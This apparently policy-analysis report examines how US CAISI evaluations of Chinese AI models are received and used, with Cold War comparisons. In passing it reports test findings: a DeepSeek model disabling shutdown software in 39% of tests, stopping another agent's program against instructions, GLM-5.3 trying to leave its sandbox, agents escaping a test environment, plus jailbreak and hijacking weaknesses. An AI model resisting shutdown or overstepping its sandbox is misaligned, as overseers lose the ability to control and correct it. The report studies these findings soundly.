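A developer may learn nothing new from an accurate, detailed finding. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek's own technical papers put its model's jailbreak rate at up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said a "risk control system" had solved the problem, but Lingua Sinica's testers still got instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives from the company's website. If DeepSeek measured this before CAISI published its first evaluation in September 2025, it already knew about the weakness and would have learned from the evaluation mainly that the US government also knew.

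Other Chinese engineers were also working on the problem before CAISI reported it. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, described a version of R1 that Huawei and Zhejiang University had retrained, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. It blocked nearly all of 14 common threats, and its success rate against jailbreaks was just over 40%. The article appeared nine days before CAISI's evaluation, so the evaluation can't have prompted the work. Later improvements in Chinese models could also come from independent repairs like this one. The developers also aimed to block politically sensitive content, which CAISI is unlikely to count as a safety improvement.

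Chinese institutions can supply similar findings themselves. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes CAICT tests, released in July 2025, of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Nine were rated as medium risk. CAICT doesn't name the models in most of the results it reports, but it could presumably tell each company privately how its own models had done, which would be much harder for an American agency to arrange.

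Fangcun AI's tests of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026 produced a finding that a developer can use. Geo News reports that the Beijing group ran 34 evaluations. The model did better than earlier V4 models on several of them, including tests involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. With explicit instructions to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

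The second figure makes the first much more useful. DeepSeek can see from it that the model is able to follow the rule but often doesn't unless prompted, and companies that use the model can partly fix the problem the same day by adding an explicit instruction. Such an instruction isn't always enough, since in another test the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory despite being told not to interfere with it. A foreign institute could have run the same tests, because Fangcun had no special access.

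An Alibaba unit has also tested its Qwen3.8 model against models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, in a late September paper described by the analyst Alex Colville. The paper found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to look for answers. Z.ai could learn about that fault from a Chinese competitor.

For Chinese developers, some of the newest information in CAISI's reports may be about American models. Z.ai can measure its own model's hacking ability, but it can't easily measure how far ahead Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are when run without their outer filters. CAISI's report on Z.ai's model is meant to inform Americans, but it also gives Z.ai information about its American competitors.

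### How little Chinese developers publish

Outsiders would have trouble detecting a repair even if one had been made. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those results were available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

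The count measures what the companies publish and gives little indication of how much they test in private. It may also make their disclosure look somewhat worse than it is. According to Arab 48, SemiAnalysis included 116 research models as well as 741 meant for products, and did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that released one model in ten sizes and published results for one of them would therefore score 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the companies' percentages to rank their safety, and it gave no comparable figure for American developers.

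SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The counting method can't explain that gap, which matters more to anyone looking for a response to CAISI's biology finding.

Developers disclose so little that their silence is weak evidence that they didn't act. Suppose there is an even chance that a developer repairs a fault after a foreign report, and that it publishes evidence of one repair in ten. If nothing appears, the chance of a repair falls only from 50% to about 47%. Testing the next model would be much more informative than waiting for an announcement. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company over safety testing of V3.2, which it released after CAISI's first report, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company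 skipped its tests or kept the results private.

### Shared tools as a second channel

Evaluators in the two countries also learn from each other's methods. Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Cybench and the British program Inspect, as CAISI has, and Z.ai relies even more on Western tools. The *GLM-5.3* card reports results on ExploitBench and on ExploitGym, the test environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped before breaking into Hugging Face in July. Z.ai ran many of its tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to mark answers on a test of difficult academic questions, so it evidently does not reject American methods on principle.

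There is much less evidence that Americans use Chinese tools. The nine capability benchmarks in CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 all came from American universities, OpenAI or CAISI itself. With little effort, CAISI could try Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepSafe tools on an American model to see whether they catch anything its own tests miss.

Z.ai's footnotes show how useful this channel can be. Z.ai reports that a check against cheating in the programming benchmark SWE-Marathon was so broad that it could reject valid solutions, so it used a language model to inspect them instead. Two other tasks in the same benchmark no longer ran because some Nvidia software had changed, and the card gives the setting that fixes them. Z.ai also found that a check in another benchmark, PostTrainBench, wrongly flagged some models for using forbidden outside services.

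An American tester who uses either benchmark can apply these corrections immediately and confirm that they work. The corrections don't embarrass either government or reveal a weakness that anyone could exploit. But they improve tests rather than models, so they can't replace a warning about a particular biological or cyber risk.

### The trade-off over detail

CAISI did not publish the biology questions that GLM-5.2 answered, or the answers. That decision is easy to defend, because publishing them would give anyone planning an attack a list of questions that a government considers sensitive, perhaps with some correct answers. But without them, Z.ai can do much less with CAISI's finding.

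The case for secrecy is weaker for some other details. Publishing a jailbreak for GLM-5.2 would add little danger, because someone who can remove the model's refusals by altering its weights hardly needs one. But a hijacker doesn't control the victim's copy of the model and needs a text that works on it as it is. Publishing such a text could put companies at risk for as long as they use the model, which may be long after its developer has released a safer one.

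Testers could warn developers before publishing their results. Software researchers already do this when they find a security flaw, and keep the details under embargo while the maker prepares a fix. Z.ai set up a public register for such flaws alongside GLM-5.3. On August 18 it listed 2,436 findings, 2,383 of them still under embargo, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Several Chinese security groups had contributed to it, so the people who would receive a warning from CAISI are familiar with the practice.

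A warning is most valuable before the weights are public. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which gave it time to respond to a warning, but CAISI published its assessment in September, after the delay had ended. To warn Z.ai during such a delay, CAISI would have to test the model through Z.ai's own service or ask for early access. It would also have to temporarily withhold its findings from American companies that might be about to adopt the model.

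Another drawback of advance notice is that the recipient may not be able to keep it confidential. Chinese rules govern how researchers and companies disclose flaws in networks. Colville reports that Z.ai later removed its register and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. It isn't clear whether the rules would cover a jailbreak or a hijacking text. An American official would still have to consider that Chinese government agencies might see a warning to Z.ai before the model's American users knew about the fault.

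CAISI could also put the sensitive material in a restricted annex and publish the rest, but it would need a Chinese recipient for the annex. China's self-described counterpart to the American and British institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not appear to be set up to test models. It could probably forward an annex, but another body might have to check the contents. Sending the annex directly to Z.ai would get it to the engineers sooner but leave out the officials who decide the rules for releasing models.

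An annex could also spoil the test. If Z.ai had the biology questions, it could train its next model to refuse exactly those and score well without becoming much safer. CAISI could limit this by sharing half the questions and keeping the other half for the next evaluation. It already divides its hijacking scenarios in a similar way, choosing the strongest attacks on one set and measuring their success on another. But even half the questions would be sensitive, and CAISI would have to explain to its own government why it was helping a Chinese competitor improve its product.

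The easiest improvement would be for CAISI to publish more of its harmless material. It could break down its biology results by broad subject, state how many questions it asked, and release some innocuous examples with the rules for marking them. Z.ai could then build a similar test, though a model might treat the innocuous examples differently from the real questions. Even a breakdown by broad subject would give attackers a hint about where GLM-5.2 is weakest, but anyone with the weights can find that out by testing the model.

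## Do these publications make the other side defensive?

Publishing more detail would help Z.ai's engineers only if they and their government were still willing to take American findings seriously. Beijing's reactions to three kinds of American publication give some idea of whether they are. CAISI released its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek with hostile words from a cabinet secretary, but its 2026 reports were drier and more technical. In September 2026, three American security agencies published an accusation that Chinese companies were copying American models on a huge scale. Beijing answered the accusation angrily, but it doesn't appear to have answered the DeepSeek evaluation.

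### Hostile words and no known reply

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called DeepSeek's models "adversary AI" in NIST's announcement. The next day he went further, writing on X that "allowing our adversaries to control AI poses serious risks to our security", according to Tom's Hardware. CAISI had tested how well three models solved problems and resisted attacks, and such tests can't establish who should control AI.

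Neither China's foreign ministry nor its commerce ministry seems to have replied, in Chinese or in English, and no public answer from DeepSeek is known. This suggests that even wording this provocative does not by itself make Beijing defensive.

Chinese officials had defended DeepSeek twice earlier that year. In March, bureaus of the US Commerce Department reportedly banned it from government devices. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*). In June, an anonymous American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. China's defence ministry called this "slander and smear" (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*).

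The report's timing may partly explain the silence in September. CAISI published it on September 30, the day before China's week-long National Day holiday, when the foreign ministry usually suspends its daily briefings. By the time journalists could ask about the report, it was no longer news.

The framing did draw criticism from elsewhere. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare and pointed out that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data.

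### The plainer reports of 2026

CAISI's next notice, on Kimi K2 Thinking, began with praise for the model. The 2026 reports kept this plainer style, and Beijing doesn't appear to have answered the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro either. The best-known doubts about that evaluation came from Western writers, such as those at The Decoder. Its main finding was also unlikely to offend, since, as CFR noted, DeepSeek had itself admitted to trailing the frontier by three to six months.

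This silence has other possible explanations. CAISI published on May 1, another Chinese public holiday. Eight days earlier, the White House had accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese ones, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said these campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Chinese officials may have focused on this accusation because it was more serious than the claim of an eight-month lag.

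Silence from Beijing about the July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would mean more, because those reports did not coincide with a holiday. It is less certain, though, that nobody there replied. Kimi K3 is a particularly useful case because, that same month, its hacking ability was evaluated and Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of copying an Anthropic model to build it.

DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制* ("US warns of sanctions on Chinese AI companies; Beijing accuses US firms of distilling models and threatens countermeasures") quotes China's commerce ministry calling the American charges baseless and a typical case of AI "hegemonism". The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and promised to take all necessary measures if Washington seriously harmed Chinese interests. As DW reports it, the statement addressed copying and the threat of sanctions, not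 hacking.

### The distillation advisory

In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

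The advisory described methods as well as motives. The companies allegedly spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms, as CyberScoop reported, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies told American companies how to defend themselves but did not measure any Chinese model's performance or safeguards, so the advisory identified no flaws for Chinese engineers to fix.

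Beijing responded within a day. Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations" and said the two countries should cooperate more on AI. She also said she had not read the specific reports, according to the state-run Global Times, so she can't have been reacting to the advisory's exact wording, except for any harsher phrases that the journalist who asked about it may have passed on.

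The commerce ministry gave a much fuller answer, which the National Law Review has translated. It called the charge baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, including American ones. It accused Washington of a double standard, saying that Chinese companies share their models openly and that American developers had disclosed distilling them. It also objected to security agencies intervening in what it considered a commercial matter.

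The ministry ended by warning that China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies. But it also said China was ready for "constructive and professional discussions" in the AI dialogue that the two presidents had agreed to hold. Beijing did not withdraw from talks even after a direct accusation of theft that hinted at state complicity.

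The statement was more specific in Chinese than in the official English summary. The Chinese report by Xinhua, the state news agency, includes one of the statement's few concrete grievances, that some American AI companies put broad geographical restrictions in their user agreements and that the advisory seemed to endorse them. Xinhua's English version, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), omits this complaint, so an American negotiator who read only the English would have missed it. The complaint matters for testing because such restrictions also make it harder for Chinese institutes to evaluate Claude or GPT.

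State media and a Chinese researcher took the same position as the ministry. Chen and Li (2026) wrote in the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory provided no evidence. They quoted Liu Wei, a laboratory director at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who accused Washington of forcibly linking companies' technical work to the Chinese military to justify more sanctions.

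But the article also defended safety testing. Unnamed experts warned that if political tension restricted normal exchanges over models and safety tests, it would harm "AI safety evaluation itself". As an example, they cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to UK AISI for testing before release. The newspaper probably wouldn't have used that example if it wanted readers to see all foreign testing as hostile.

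The Chinese companies said less than their government. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried.

### Does the wording explain the reaction?

Hostile wording doesn't seem to explain much of Beijing's reaction to the three kinds of publication. The evaluation with the most hostile wording got no known official reply, and neither did the plainer evaluation of V4 Pro. Beijing reacted strongly only to the advisory, which differed from both evaluations in what it alleged. The other episodes from 2025 and 2026 show a similar pattern.

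| Date | American action | Type | Known official Chinese reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Reported ban on DeepSeek on Commerce Department devices | Restriction | Foreign ministry objected |
| June 2025 | Claim that DeepSeek helps China's military | Accusation | Defence ministry: "slander and smear" |
| September 2025 | CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, with Lutnick's statement | Evaluation | None |
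| April 2026 | White House memo on distillation | Accusation | Embassy: "pure slander" |
| May 2026 | CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Evaluation | None |
| July 2026 | Accusation against Moonshot AI and threat of sanctions | Accusation | Commerce ministry: baseless, with a threat of countermeasures |
| September 2026 | Distillation advisory | Accusation | Foreign and commerce ministries |

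If Beijing had chosen at random which five of these seven events to answer, there would have been a 1 in 21 chance that the two it left out were the evaluations. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because the list isn't a fair sample. Accusations that drew an angry reply get into the news, so they are easier to find than ones Beijing ignored.

The accusations also differed from the evaluations in several ways, any of which could have produced the stronger reaction. The accusations were of misconduct, whereas CAISI reported weaknesses. Some came with a threat of sanctions, during a long dispute over American export controls on chips. The advisory came from security agencies, which was one of the commerce ministry's complaints, while CAISI belongs to a standards agency.

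Summit timing is a less convincing explanation for why the reactions differed. The White House memo came out weeks before President Trump's visit to Beijing, and the advisory weeks before another planned meeting with Xi Jinping, so Chinese officials may have wanted to avoid looking weak. But CAISI also published its V4 Pro evaluation before the same visit, and its first DeepSeek evaluation a month before the two presidents met in South Korea.

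Three cases can't settle the question, and only two of them are evaluations. A better test would compare several evaluations with similar findings, all released outside Chinese holidays, some with a politician's attack and some without. Beijing might also react without saying anything, for example by discouraging companies from answering CAISI's questions or releasing their weights. The House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. That would make one-sided testing much harder, but nothing connects the idea to CAISI's reports, and it would also suit companies that want to start charging for their best models.

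Content probably matters in the other direction too. Guancha's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) ("Latest report: US lead over China in AI falls to 3%, a record low") readily reported Bloomberg Intelligence's flattering estimate. The Shanghai news site also included the analyst's warnings that rankings change and that China's AI industry might not make a profit until 2030. Chinese media will evidently publish a foreign measurement that includes some bad news, at least when the main result is good.

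### Whom the reports are written for

CAISI writes mainly for Americans. In August 2025, two months before the DeepSeek evaluation, Senator Young's office (2025) posted a letter with a request for Lutnick to look for backdoors in Chinese open models. It also included questions about whether the models sent American data to China or its military, and how he planned to use CAISI to investigate harm to American businesses and individuals. The evaluation covered only some of these concerns, but was plainly written for people with such concerns. NIST warned of risks to "application developers, consumers and U.S. national security", and didn't mention what DeepSeek might do about them.

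People in Washington took up the findings quickly. Within a week, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, published *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), which described the results as a "head-to-head matchup" that America was winning for now. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned". Neither piece was written for readers who could repair a DeepSeek model.

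A report written for Americans can still inform Chinese engineers. But its publisher has little reason to care how Beijing receives it, and a politician who adds a statement to it has an incentive to please voters and colleagues at home.

### From test result to policy

The foreword to the House report of November 20, 2026 cites NIST's judgement that Z.ai's newest model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Two paragraphs earlier, it says that Beijing is "using stolen intelligence to close the gap" with the United States. CAISI's result was a neutral measurement, but a Chinese official who reads it in the House report will find it used to support an accusation.

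The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would also stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on Chinese models. The proposals would extend an existing order that bans only DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies.

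That order had already drawn a scornful response when it became public in October. The title of Global Times' *华盛顿徒劳地望着DeepSeek尾灯开罚单* (2026) pictures Washington writing traffic tickets while staring in vain at DeepSeek's tail lights. The article complained that the charges consisted of "may", "perhaps" and "worry", without one proven case. It countered that a new DeepSeek model had just topped the open-source ranking on a coding leaderboard. It also said that talking about cooperation while issuing bans would erode trust.

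It isn't clear whether the order relied on CAISI's work. But the complaint about missing evidence would be harder to make against CAISI's figures, because they record what models did in tests. Global Times also argued that DeepSeek's openness lets users everywhere check its performance and security, and CAISI could reasonably reply that it had checked both.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants such findings published much faster. Its 2026 report *Red Lines* recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release, covering weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking. It also recommends that CISA issue alerts and that the government coordinate a response with allies. Early warnings would help users, since many download a popular model in its first days.

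A 72-hour deadline would also have drawbacks. UK AISI and CAISI spent a week on Kimi K3 and ran only a selection of cyber tests, and CAISI needed about three weeks to finish its assessment of GLM-5.2. A three-day report would probably have to rely on public benchmarks and known attacks, most of which a developer can run itself. The deadline would also leave almost no time to warn the developer privately. And if the Commerce Department published a report after every major Chinese release but not after American ones, Chinese readers might well see the assessments as a routine attack, even if the testing was careful.

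The Chinese journal *文化纵横* (*Beijing Cultural Review*) translated the CNAS report at length, and the business site Huxiu reposted it as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), or "US hawks' report makes rare admission of 'losses on two fronts'". In its introduction, the journal calls the report a product of confrontational thinking and says that hawks use such "security threats" to lobby for suppressing China. It advises people to read the report critically, as a guide to American attitudes rather than as objective fact.

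Even so, the translation kept much of the technical content. It reports that DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with a human average of 22.6%, and that the most rigorous American studies of AI and biological weapons had left out Chinese models. It also reports that R1 refused harmful cyber requests less than half as often as two American models did. The Chinese text calls these requests that "the US side considers" harmful, wording that was probably added in translation. Chinese readers therefore got the findings along with a reason to doubt the people who produced them.

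### The case for warning users anyway

American users have a strong claim to the information, whatever Beijing thinks of it. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites OpenRouter data showing that 60% of American requests through the service in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The House report warns that such figures could greatly understate use because they miss companies that run the models on their own machines. A company that builds an email agent on an easily hijacked model needs to know about the weakness, and CAISI would be failing at its job if it withheld that information to avoid giving offence.

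The House report also describes more direct harm. It says someone used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. It adds that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

But these examples don't support the recommended bans very well. An attacker can download a DeepSeek model whether or not a federal agency uses it. The bans would protect agencies from hijacking or a hidden backdoor in their own software, which is a different risk. Uren found the report "a bit handwavy" on that risk, since its main warning was about problems that ordinary tests might miss, which any AI system could have. The companies in the investigation seemed to be taking sensible precautions already. DoorDash, for example,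 said it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

Beijing could see almost any result as hostile because of how Washington uses the findings. In 2025, DeepSeek's models did badly, and Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In 2026, Z.ai's model did well at hacking, and the House committees concluded that the danger was growing. Both conclusions may be right, because a model can be insecure for its users and still useful to attackers, but a Chinese developer would find it hard to imagine a score that would reassure Washington about its product.

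Political pressure can also affect customers without new evidence about safety. Cursor, an American coding company that built a model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor's owner, SpaceX, develops a competing model, which may have been another reason. If customers leave because of politics, a Chinese developer gains less by fixing the faults CAISI reports.

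CAISI could reduce this problem without withholding anything from users. It could say which precautions work against each weakness and whether American models need them too, as they would need many of DoorDash's. This would make its warnings useful to people who keep using Chinese models, and harder to read as instructions to buy American ones. The Commerce Department could also publish the results without a politician's statement. Beijing appears to have been silent in 2025, so this might change little, but it would take almost no effort.

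### Why a measured lead doesn't reassure Americans

Qian, a researcher at GovAI, doubts that publishing the size of the American lead would make Washington less anxious and so less inclined to treat every Chinese model as a threat. People in Washington told her that the United States would be more comfortable slowing its own AI development if it were further ahead. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Judging by American policy, she thinks the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

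Qian argues that the fear survives because people move from the measured gap to other supposed Chinese advantages, such as talent, electricity, data or the popularity of open models. She calls these arguments the "but China" bundle and thinks much of it is wrong or irrelevant to progress at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

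If she is right, more accurate estimates of capability lag won't calm anyone who has never decided what lag would be safe. The House report fits her argument fairly well. It says that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas such as cybersecurity, but doesn't say what lead would be adequate. A large lead can also be used to argue for keeping tough policies in place. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took the continuing gap as a sign that export controls were working.

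Her argument probably goes too far if it means that measurements have no effect. McGuire also observed that V4 caused much less alarm than R1 had in January 2025, which he attributed partly to its weaker performance relative to American models. CAISI hadn't yet published its evaluation, so it can't have caused the milder reaction, but the reaction suggests that some Americans adjust their fears to the evidence. It is also reasonable to worry more about GLM-5.3 than about earlier models if it really can write working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview.

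### American reactions to Chinese tests

American alarm about Chinese AI has mostly followed the release of new models. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 "rocked the internet", according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have much better models in private. Tests published by another country can't resolve that worry, because they cover only the models its testers can access.

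Chinese tests of American models have so far given Washington little to be defensive about. They are unofficial, some of their results are favorable to American developers, and they have not led to any known ban on an American product. Jack Clark's newsletter discussed Shanghai AI Laboratory's first report with interest and without resentment.

The comparison therefore doesn't show that Americans take criticism better. The closest equivalent to the 2025 DeepSeek release would be a Chinese ministry publishing Claude's failures under the heading "adversary AI", with a minister warning the public not to rely on it. The Chinese commerce ministry's claim that American companies distil Chinese models comes somewhat closer, since it is official and accuses them of the same practice. But the ministry calls that practice normal. How Washington would respond to an official Chinese test with a hostile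 message is still unknown.

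## What did earlier public assessments of a rival achieve?

Governments assessed their rivals' strengths and faults long before AI models existed. In 1981 the Pentagon published a booklet on Soviet forces, and the Soviet government responded with one on American forces. The US State Department and the Chinese government have reported on each other's human rights for years. In the nuclear arms talks that began in 1969, American negotiators used their intelligence on Soviet forces but did not publish it. The comparisons with AI testing below are this report's own.

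### *Soviet Military Power* and its reply

The Pentagon's booklet *Soviet Military Power* began when US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his NATO counterparts asked for something unclassified that would tell the public about the Soviet threat, according to the Pentagon's intelligence agency (DIA, 2016). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power* (1981) reported that officials spent months declassifying material for the booklet, and that it condensed briefings already given to NATO's defence ministers.

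Washington and Moscow were competing for a largely European audience, and neither needed to persuade the other. A memo to President Reagan, now in the Reagan Library, describes how the US government broadcast Weinberger's press conference to Europe by satellite on September 29, 1981, and gathered leading European defence writers in Brussels to watch it. Moscow answered the Pentagon's report within months with *Whence the Threat to Peace*, which NZPA's *Rejoinder to Pentagon* described as an attempt to turn West Europeans against America over nuclear arms.

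NZPA described the Soviet booklet's subject as the American "war machine", so Moscow was at least partly answering the Pentagon with an account of American forces. It is less clear whether the booklet also corrected any of the Pentagon's figures. To correct a count of its own missiles convincingly, Moscow would have had to publish the right number, and it kept such numbers secret even from many of its diplomats.

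The Pentagon had planned only one edition, but Weinberger told a Senate committee in December 1982 that he would update it. The preface to the 1983 edition, also in the Reagan Library, repeated the first edition's claim that there was "nothing hypothetical about the Soviet military machine". The Soviet reply evidently hadn't softened the Pentagon's tone.

The booklet mixed measurements with claims about motives. In the 1983 chapter on nuclear forces, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the Pentagon wrote that Soviet leaders wanted "to induce paralysis and create disarray in the free societies". Moscow could only deny such a claim, whereas it could have corrected a wrong number by publishing a better one. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes how an influential group of Americans in the 1970s similarly took the Soviet build-up as proof that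 Moscow wanted to be able to disarm the United States in a first strike. Podvig doubts that even a theoretical ability to destroy America's land-based missiles would have brought Moscow any real political gain.

What happened next in arms control is hard to attribute to either booklet. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) attributes the failure of two summits in the 1980s mainly to missile defence. Washington wanted to test its systems in space, while Moscow wanted to confine the work to laboratories. The two sides disagreed about what each should be allowed to do, so more accurate booklets wouldn't have settled that dispute.

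### Two governments report on each other's human rights

The US State Department reports every year on human rights in nearly 200 countries, and China's cabinet, the State Council, has responded with reports on the United States alone. *Human Rights Record of the United States in 2007* (2008) came out two days after the American report, *Human Rights Record of the United States in 2011* (2012) one day after, and *Human Rights Record of the United States in 2016* (2017) on the same day.

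Nobody can research and write a national human rights report in a day, so Chinese officials must have prepared most of each one before they saw the American report. They were therefore responding much more to its publication than to its findings.

The Chinese reports made specific criticisms. The March 2008 report covered violent crime, restrictions on joining unions and the war in Iraq, according to VOA Tibetan's *China Issues Report Countering US on Human Rights Violations*. The 2016 report included police brutality, gun violence and money in politics. But VOA noted that much of the 2016 material came from American news outlets, so American officials could have read it already. The State Council said it was helping a government that refused to "hold up a mirror to look at itself", The Washington Times (2016) reported.

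It is much harder to establish whether these reports changed either country's conduct. Both governments kept publishing them, and China's complaints about American hypocrisy stayed much the same, so neither government seems to have persuaded the other to stop publishing. A report might still help a reformer inside the criticised country without either government admitting it. But if an American city reformed its police after a Chinese report, the journalists whose work the State Council had quoted would deserve more of the credit.

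Chinese tests of American AI models haven't followed this pattern so far, because they report new measurements and the first came before CAISI's tests. But a Chinese ministry could easily start following it by collecting known faults in American models and publishing them the day after each CAISI report.

### American figures in the first arms talks

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in 1969. Early on, the head of the Soviet delegation, Vladimir Semenov, became confused about whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile. The SS-9 was much larger. Allison (1974), in *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, recounts that General Nikolai Ogarkov corrected Semenov, then asked an American delegate to stop discussing Soviet weapons so specifically, because such matters "need not concern our civilian colleagues".

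Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, confirmed the general's discomfort in an interview with the broadcaster WGBH. He recalled that Washington let his delegation tell the Soviet side how many missile submarines the Soviet Union had, and that the Soviet military disliked this because its own civilians were learning the number.

Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, went further at a 1994 conference. In *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, the conference transcript edited by Savranskaya and Welch, he says that Soviet negotiators waited for the Americans to offer figures and then accepted or adjusted them, so that "all the numbers were American". In another transcript, from the National Security Archive, he recalls that Soviet diplomats didn't know the names of their own weapons and used the Western ones. He saw the bomber that NATO called Backfire only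 in a photograph in an American magazine.

Dobrynin was exaggerating about the numbers. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records an argument between Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's security adviser, and a Soviet deputy minister over a paper from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that listed 62 submarines and 950 launchers. Kissinger had reached 62 by his own calculation. He started with the 41 to 43 modern submarines that the Americans thought existed, added older ones that Moscow would convert to reach 48, and then added submarines that would replace old land-based missiles. He rejected the way the Soviets reached 48, but said it made "no difference" how they arrived at 62. He also said he had thought both sides were working from the figures he had given Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. American figures were therefore the starting point, but the Soviets had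 their own when they needed them.

The two sides could agree on a total and still disagree about what counted toward it. According to Smith, Moscow claimed to have many more submarines under construction than American intelligence could see, perhaps because the two sides meant different things by "under construction". After the deal, he says, the White House needed five drafts to produce a consistent account of what it had agreed to.

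The Americans got little information in return. Paul Nitze, another member of the delegation, said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Paul Nitze* (1987) that the United States had hoped each side would tell the other about its forces and intentions, but that the Soviets took "quite a different view". William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the delegation, called the talks more "a U.S. monologue" than a dialogue in the U.S. Senate Committee on Government Operations hearing *International Negotiation* (1973), and complained that the Soviet side avoided specifics, "particularly when it came to numbers".

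Van Cleave had a motive to stress how little Moscow gave, because he opposed the resulting agreements and thought American eagerness had produced a bad bargain. But Dobrynin had no reason to help him, and their accounts agree on this point. The two countries nevertheless signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an agreement freezing offensive missiles in 1972. Evidently, information from one side can support an agreement even when the other doesn't reciprocate, provided both want the agreement for other reasons.

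Smith's delegation also gave its figures to Soviet negotiators in private. When journalists in Moscow asked Smith about American intelligence estimates, he declined to share them. The first arms talks are therefore better evidence for using one side's findings inside a negotiation than for publishing them.

### National technical means and agreed data

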